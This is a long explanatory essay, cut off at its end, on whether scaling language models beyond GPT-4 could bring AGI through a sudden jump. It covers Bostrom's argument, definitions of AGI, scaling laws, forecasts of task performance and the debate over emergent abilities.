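# Could scaling beyond GPT-4 produce AGI through a sudden jump in capability?

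## What did Bostrom claim, and what would count as a sudden jump to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the recent debate about how AGI might arrive concerns language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scaling them. Scaling means training a model of broadly the same kind with more parameters, data and computation, which improves its performance. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors, and people began to ask whether the next model or the one after might be AGI. That November, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, said he saw nothing that would necessarily prevent it.

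### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training and until recently the largest, a program feeds text into the network, compares its prediction with the words that actually follow, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of pieces of data.

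Post-training comes afterwards. In one common method, people judge which of several answers is most useful, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Another method uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles, and reinforces chains of reasoning that reach the correct answer. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models. These became prominent in 2024, so they were not among the models Bostrom was considering.

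Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute allows for more parameters and more data. Up to GPT-4, each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT series used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, or about 10,000 times from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the increase over the same period was about 300,000 times in "effective" compute, which also accounts for algorithms that get more out of each operation. In 2023, people could reasonably expect a model named "GPT-5" to use about 100 times the compute of GPT-4.

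### Bostrom's argument

Florence Read of the British website UnHerd asked Bostrom how close the world was to the singularity, or to an AGI that escapes human control. In the interview, which UnHerd (2023) published that November, he replied that there was "no obvious clear barrier" that would necessarily keep systems from reaching this level in the next year or the year after, meaning 2024 or 2025. He added that this did not make it the most likely scenario. His reasons fit into a short argument:

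1. Scaling from GPT-3 to GPT-4 unlocked new abilities.
2. Performance on a task can spike. Bostrom's example was grokking, in which a network that at first memorises examples abruptly picks up the principle behind them.
3. Nobody knows what scaling GPT-4 to GPT-5 will do.
4. Therefore nothing known rules out AGI within about two years.

Bostrom's conclusion follows from his premises, but it is modest. It describes what was known in 2023, and the words "obvious", "clear" and "necessarily" each allow for a barrier that nobody had yet noticed, or one that would probably, but not certainly, hold. He gave no probability, so someone who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at 1% and someone who put it at 40% could both have agreed with him. For the same reason, the fact that 2025 ended without AGI does not prove him wrong.

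Other forecasters have given numbers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel (2026) published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Events can count for or against such estimates in a way they can't for a claim that something is merely possible.

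The argument is weakest in its step from new abilities to AGI. A model can gain some new abilities without gaining all the ones AGI requires, and grokking is a spike on only one task. Reaching human-level performance across all tasks would require many spikes at once, or a single capacity from which the rest follow. Bostrom did not argue for either in the interview. In his remarks as recorded by UnHerd, he also conflated two triggers for the spike: a network having enough neurons and a network having seen enough examples. Scaling usually increases both, but evidence that one network suddenly improves late in its training is not evidence that a larger network will be suddenly better than a smaller one.

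Bostrom's later remarks differ somewhat. In a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, he described a jump that comes from one missing insight instead of from scale. That September, Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reported that he was impressed by the speed of recent developments and quoted him as saying that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI. In early 2026, an interviewer asked him whether the greater danger lay in a sudden breakthrough or in a slow accumulation of power. He did not choose, and said only that developments "will be rapid", according to Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026). In the same interview he said he had revised his view of how long AI systems would be roughly human-level and able to hold a conversation without yet being superintelligent. He said this period has turned out to last at least several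 years, which counts against the expectation that AI would pass through the human range in one step.

The rival view is that larger models of the same kind will not reach AGI, because AGI requires theoretical breakthroughs that nobody has yet made. In 2023, IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse* summarised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's particularly firm view that the field was no closer to AGI than it had been 30 years earlier.

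Bostrom concedes part of this in his missing-insight scenario. If an idea is missing, scale alone may not be enough, and the disagreement is over how many ideas are needed and how hard they are to find.

### Three definitions of AGI

Most definitions of AGI don't mention human control. Read's question set a higher bar, since an AI could match people at every cognitive task and still be under their control.

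OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is something one could measure, but the definition has drawbacks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind noted that some tasks that call for intelligence have no clear market value, and that a system able to do valuable work might never get the chance, for legal or social reasons. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter did, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

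Morris and colleagues proposed a scale rather than a single threshold. They rate a system on generality, the range of tasks it can handle, and on performance, how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" AGI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" and "Exceptional" raise that threshold to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging and thought that Competent best matched what most people had meant by AGI. They judged that OpenAI's definition corresponds to Exceptional, two levels higher. They did not build a test or specify what share of tasks a system must pass.

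In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten broad abilities at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

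| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two and a half years, but the gains were very uneven. Sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing, account for 10 of the 30 extra points. Long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, because a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one of many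 reasonable choices. Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out its own taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

The answer depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that generality is what matters, so the language models of the day were already AGIs. If they were right, AGI had arrived before Bostrom spoke to UnHerd, and his question was already out of date. Early in 2026 Todd checked the current models against the definitions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks and colleagues in *Do we already have AGI?*, and found that the models met none of them. For example, they were still worse than almost anyone at managing a project that took more than a couple of days.

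The argument broke out again in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks paper, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using a definition it had published a year earlier. Forrester calls this first stage "competent", as Morris and colleagues do, but sets a much lower standard. Its competent AGI works effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, whereas theirs must equal the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. People who agree about what Astra can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is a competent AGI.

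### Three senses of a jump

A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts. People who argue about jumps in AI often have different trends in mind, and evidence about one trend may be of little use in judging another.

Some people use "sudden jump" to mean a jump in one skill as models grow. Researchers look for this by plotting scores on a single task against model size or training compute. They call a skill an emergent ability if small models fail, larger ones succeed, and the change could not be predicted from the small models' scores. Bostrom's point about GPT-3 and GPT-4 concerns this kind of jump. But successive models differ in more than size. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and a year later OpenAI's o1 answered 70% of them correctly. OpenAI had made o1 by applying reinforcement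 learning to GPT-4o, an existing model, so scale alone does not explain the rise.

Others mean a jump in general ability between two releases. This sense matters most for Bostrom's scenario, in which one generation falls short of AGI and the next reaches it. Detecting such a jump requires a single score for general ability and a trend to compare it with. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.2 points on this index. That was the largest step between successive record-holders from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, where the average was about 1.8. But the uncertainty ranges of the two models' scores overlap, and a step to AGI would presumably need to be far larger. The scores of 27 and 57 from Hendrycks and colleagues are too few to show whether progress between them was smooth.

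Definitions can also create the appearance of a jump between releases. Under the levels of Morris and colleagues, a model might be expert at many tasks and still rate as Emerging because it is weak at too many others. If developers then fixed a single weakness that affected many of those tasks, such as the inability to keep learning, the rating could rise quickly even though most of the model's skills had barely changed. Morris and colleagues expected that progress between levels might be uneven and that the ability to learn new skills might speed it up. This is probably the most favourable reading of Bostrom's missing-insight scenario, and memory storage, which scored zero, is an obvious candidate for the missing ability.

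The remaining sense is a jump in the pace of progress, in which models start improving faster but no single model need stand out. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that the length of the coding, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months before 2024 and now doubles about every four. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explored a much more extreme acceleration, in which AI improves itself. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they cannot rule out further acceleration over the next few years. They conclude that if progress does keep accelerating, society may go through a series of transformative changes, with the arrival of human-level AGI as only one of them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea of one decisive leap.

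## What can be predicted when a model is made larger?

Before developers train a large model, they can usually forecast its loss (the average error of its predictions) from much smaller models. Researchers call the formulas behind these forecasts scaling laws. Developers are much worse at forecasting which tasks the model will be able to do. Bostrom's third premise, that nobody knew what scaling GPT-4 would do, is therefore only partly true.

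### How loss falls as models grow

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is about 0.1 if the probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two are not limiting performance. Under a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.95 for the number of parameters. The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, made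 little difference. The trends showed no sign of bending at the largest sizes, though the researchers noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

They also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. The field broadly followed this advice, which turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Part of the explanation was that the 2020 study had used the same training schedule for every model, which understated how well shorter runs could perform. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter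 of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher. A scaling law therefore describes a particular way of training, and a better training method can shift the whole curve.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

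- L is the model's loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of data.
- A and B are constants that set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly the penalties shrink.

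Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so ten times more parameters and ten times more data require 100 times the compute. Putting Chinchilla's own size into the formula, and then scaling it up twice, gives these results:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
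|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute, about the size of the step between GPT generations up to GPT-4, lowers the loss by 0.12, and the second lowers it by 0.06. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token rises from 14% to 16% and then to 17%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18%. Both penalties shrink smoothly, so the formula can't produce a jump in loss at any size.

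### How reliable the forecasts are

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, partly by reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded its constants too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, the losses in the first two rows of the table become 1.97 and 1.89, so the hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The corrected formula also agrees better with Hoffmann and colleagues' main advice, since it gives an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the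 ratio used for Chinchilla.

Even without such mistakes, several sets of constants can fit the same runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other constants that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. The curves are nearly flat at this scale, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

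Careful teams have nonetheless made accurate forecasts. Delphi is an open family of models trained with a single recipe at many sizes. Before training the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, its developers published a forecast of its final loss that proved correct to within 0.2%, according to the Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The forecast used models with at most about one three-hundredth of the compute. Accuracy depended heavily on the method, though. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on Delphi's seven largest runs. The developers' own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, and a plain Chinchilla-style fit was off by 0.149. The Chinchilla-style fit's error is larger than the gain from the first hundredfold increase in the table, although the two losses come from different text and are only roughly comparable.

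### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had made a longer extrapolation three years earlier, described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, they used this curve to make a very accurate prediction of its final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that they had kept out of the training data.

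OpenAI also predicted something closer to an ability, which was how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems that ask for short Python functions. It based the forecast on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded it before training finished. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that it was almost as accurate for most of the other groups. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

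This is good evidence that some task scores are predictable. But to estimate a trend, the researchers needed problems that every small model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. They could therefore forecast how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve such problems, but not its success on problems that the smaller models never solved. Those unsolved problems matter most for the idea that a larger model might suddenly gain new abilities.

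The same report includes a case in which extrapolation would have given the wrong prediction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet, including the odds and the result, and must judge whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends on the odds, but in the test questions a good bet loses or a bad one wins. In the prompt's worked examples, the odds and the result always agree, so a model can easily learn to judge by the result instead. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, and continuing the trend would have meant an even worse score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI cited the task as an example of how "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

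### Why a known loss does not give a known ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on solving a hard problem, and a model's probability for the correct token in those places rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. One skill can therefore change a lot while the loss curve stays smooth.

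Scoring adds another difficulty. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced it by testing five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the model's result tracked training compute, first using the log probability of the correct answer and then using quantities closer to the final score.

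On a science benchmark called ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer was compared with the other options, by dividing its probability by the total for all of them, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Then marking the model right only if the correct option had the highest probability weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

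Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four choices. If it divides the remaining 60% equally, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster must know how the probability of each wrong option will change with scale, as well as that of the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the wrong options vary widely, and that averaging over many questions does not cancel out the effects.

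### How often small models predict task scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Whether a task is predictable can also depend on how researchers test the models. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The figure of 39% also comes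 from a single set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues expected that better methods might raise it.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether very small models are useful for forecasting loss, since many researchers had found them unreliable. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the results on one with 268 million. Success depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training shifts the parameters. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law was clearly visible with 64 combinations, but accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to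 the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

A well-tuned law still did not extrapolate far. When Lourie and colleagues fitted it repeatedly to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at much larger sizes. At those sizes, the forecast depends mostly on the floor E, which is hard to estimate from small models.

In their paper, they also argue, based on earlier work and their own checks on a few tasks, that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities if both learned from the same data, even if the models differ in size or design. This makes loss very useful for comparing training methods, because whichever method reaches a given loss more cheaply also reaches the matching abilities more cheaply. But loss can't be used to predict what those abilities will be at a level of loss that no model has yet reached, and the match between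 loss and abilities no longer holds if the developer changes the training data.

More recent methods predict ability from loss more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast a model's task scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

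*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for forecasting performance on tasks where small models score almost nothing. It gives models part of each problem's solution as a hint. Even weak models then get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints increase. The method fits one curve relating scores to both model size and the amount of help, then uses it to predict how a larger model would score without hints.

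They tried this on the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models' scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. The hinted method used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, and it forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. A standard curve was off by 13 points. Across all the models and benchmarks in their main comparison, including much harder mathematics and expert-level questions, the hinted method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

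This is probably the strongest evidence so far that a score can be predictable even when the small models' raw results show no trend. But the larger models already existed, so van Adrichem and colleagues were testing forecasts after the fact. For the Delphi result, they also used a stronger model, which had the solutions, to influence the weaker model's wording. Most importantly, the method needs a benchmark with known solutions, so it can forecast when models will pass a particular test but not the emergence of abilities that nobody thought to test for.

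### Was the next scale-up really unknown?

In 2023, a developer with a suitable set of smaller models could have forecast the loss of a model 100 times the scale, along with some of its scores. But there was no established way to forecast success on tasks that every smaller model failed, and AGI would require succeeding at many of them. Bostrom's statement to UnHerd that "we don't know what happens as you scale GPT-4 to GPT-5" was therefore fair about new abilities but too strong taken literally, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 predictions eight months earlier.

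This uncertainty is little reason to expect a sudden leap, though. Larger models did worse on some of the irregular tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, so surprises can go in either direction. Surprises on separate tasks also partly cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the study that supplied those 46 tasks found clearer trends when it combined results across dozens of benchmarks. One scale-up is therefore less likely to bring the sudden gains on many tasks at once that a leap to AGI would probably need.

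The forecasts also assume that the developer changes only the scale. New data can alter which abilities a model has at a given loss, and a pretraining curve does not predict the effects of a new kind of post-training. Bostrom's premise therefore applies better to changes of method than to the scaling he described.

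## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

On some tests, small models do no better than guessing, larger ones do well, and few score in between. Researchers disagree about whether the models really change suddenly or strict marking makes steady progress look sudden. The answer matters for Bostrom's argument, in which he started from the new abilities that came with GPT-4 and suggested that the next model might bring more.

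### The evidence for sudden abilities

The phrase "emergent abilities" caught on after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a chart of scores against training compute, the line for such an ability stays flat at chance level, then turns sharply upwards. They compared this to a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water freezing.

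Many of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model gets no further training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then clearly above zero at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose at about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters).

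MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is another of their cases. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with between 70 billion and 280 billion did substantially better.

The Word in Context test is especially relevant to the debate over whether progress needs new ideas or only more scale. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model performed at chance level when given one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model. But scaling the same basic design to 540 billion parameters, in Google's PaLM, was later enough to beat chance.

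The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, however. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute scored above chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

The charts also have large gaps between model sizes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that GPT-3 scored 1% on three-digit addition with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. OpenAI made no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so these scores can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or built up over a thirteenfold increase in size.

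### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

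| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model cuts its mistakes by more than half, but its score reaches only 11%. Between the last two, it eliminates less than one mistake per answer, but its score rises by 55 points. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task.

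The same reasoning explains how scores can jump while loss falls smoothly, as the scaling laws describe. A token's probability is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting an answer of n tokens entirely right is about e^(−n × loss). The longer the answer, the lower the loss must be before the model scores well. This formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that they are not, but found that the formula still gives curves much like the published ones.

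A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. It then looks unable to do the task, and any improvement in a larger model seems sudden.

They tested this explanation in three ways. First, they had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then re-marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. Performance on this measure improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula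 implies.

They next looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Of the 39 scoring rules they examined, at most 5 showed any sign of emergent abilities. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice mark that depends only on which option the model rates most likely. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since common scoring rules will account for many of the cases in any list. In a more direct test, they re-marked some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with a score that takes account of the probability the model gave each option, and the jumps disappeared.

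In their last test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tried to produce sudden abilities in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

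These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the model, but not that every reported jump arose this way. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. According to an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that, because of the paper, the 2022 work had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

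### Exact answers and hindsight

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the strict score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it would be arbitrary to give partial credit for 37. Miranda answered in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) that teachers do give partial credit, since a student who forgets to carry a one can still know how to add.

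Partial credit is better for measuring how much a model has learned, but the strict score is often better for judging what it can be trusted to do, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run. If AGI means doing people's work, a jump in the number of tasks completed correctly would matter a great deal, even if the underlying skill had improved smoothly.

A smooth curve may also be easy to draw only in hindsight. CSET points out that researchers found the smoother scores after they had found the jumps, and that finding such scores in advance is hard for complicated tasks. Its example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model's help. It is not obvious what simple, continuous score researchers could have used to predict when models would start to be useful for such planning.

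Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the difficulty of predicting new abilities with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures height can predict success. But many real tasks consist of several steps that must all go right, and people may not know what those steps are until somebody has solved the task. Without knowing the steps, they have no equivalent of height to measure.

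When Wei wrote the reply, researchers did not yet know whether smooth scores could predict strict ones for larger models. Wei noted that some abilities had been unpredictable even from models with half the compute. The hint-based method of van Adrichem and colleagues has since weakened this objection for tests with known solutions, but not for tasks like the one in the RAND experiment.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

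Some sharp changes remain even when the score gives partial credit. Wei gives the example of converting words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, where even the loss on the correct answer breaks sharply from its earlier trend. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, also praised the Stanford paper in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* but said that it was "not the full story", because other work had found jumps with continuous scores and on single-step tasks.

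For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks. They plotted the scores against each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

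Scores on eight tasks, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge questions, improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

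Du and colleagues checked whether strict marking explained the turning point on the two exams. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which can rise by any amount, and found the same turning point. They also used the Brier score, the continuous measure with which the Stanford group had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each option's probability and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

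The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the exam. Suppose a model always gives option A a probability of 100%, and A is correct a quarter of the time. Its average Brier score is 1.5. A model that always gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions, so the improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the second model is less overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 would show progress on the exam. Du and colleagues think that the largest LaMDA model was also the only one in its family to do better than this kind of informed guessing. This part of their reply is less certain because they had to assume how the Stanford group had scaled its scores.

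The threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly E + (K/N)^a, where E is the loss that remains however large the model is, and K and a are constants. The loss therefore falls below a threshold T once N is larger than K/(T − E)^(1/a). If T is only slightly above E, the required size is enormous, and if T is below E, no increase in model size alone will reach it. Scaling may therefore not produce an ability even if that ability has a threshold.

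This is good evidence that some abilities have a definite starting point that earlier scores do not reveal. It is weaker evidence that they arrive suddenly, because the scores climbed gradually after the turning point. The four tasks are also closely related, since two are exams and two are versions of the same set of mathematics problems. Du and colleagues did not test the mathematics problems with a continuous score, and their figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and way of dividing text into tokens. They also warn that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

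### Training the same model many times

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one model at each size, because training a large model repeatedly would cost too much. But training involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines the network's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see how much the seed matters.

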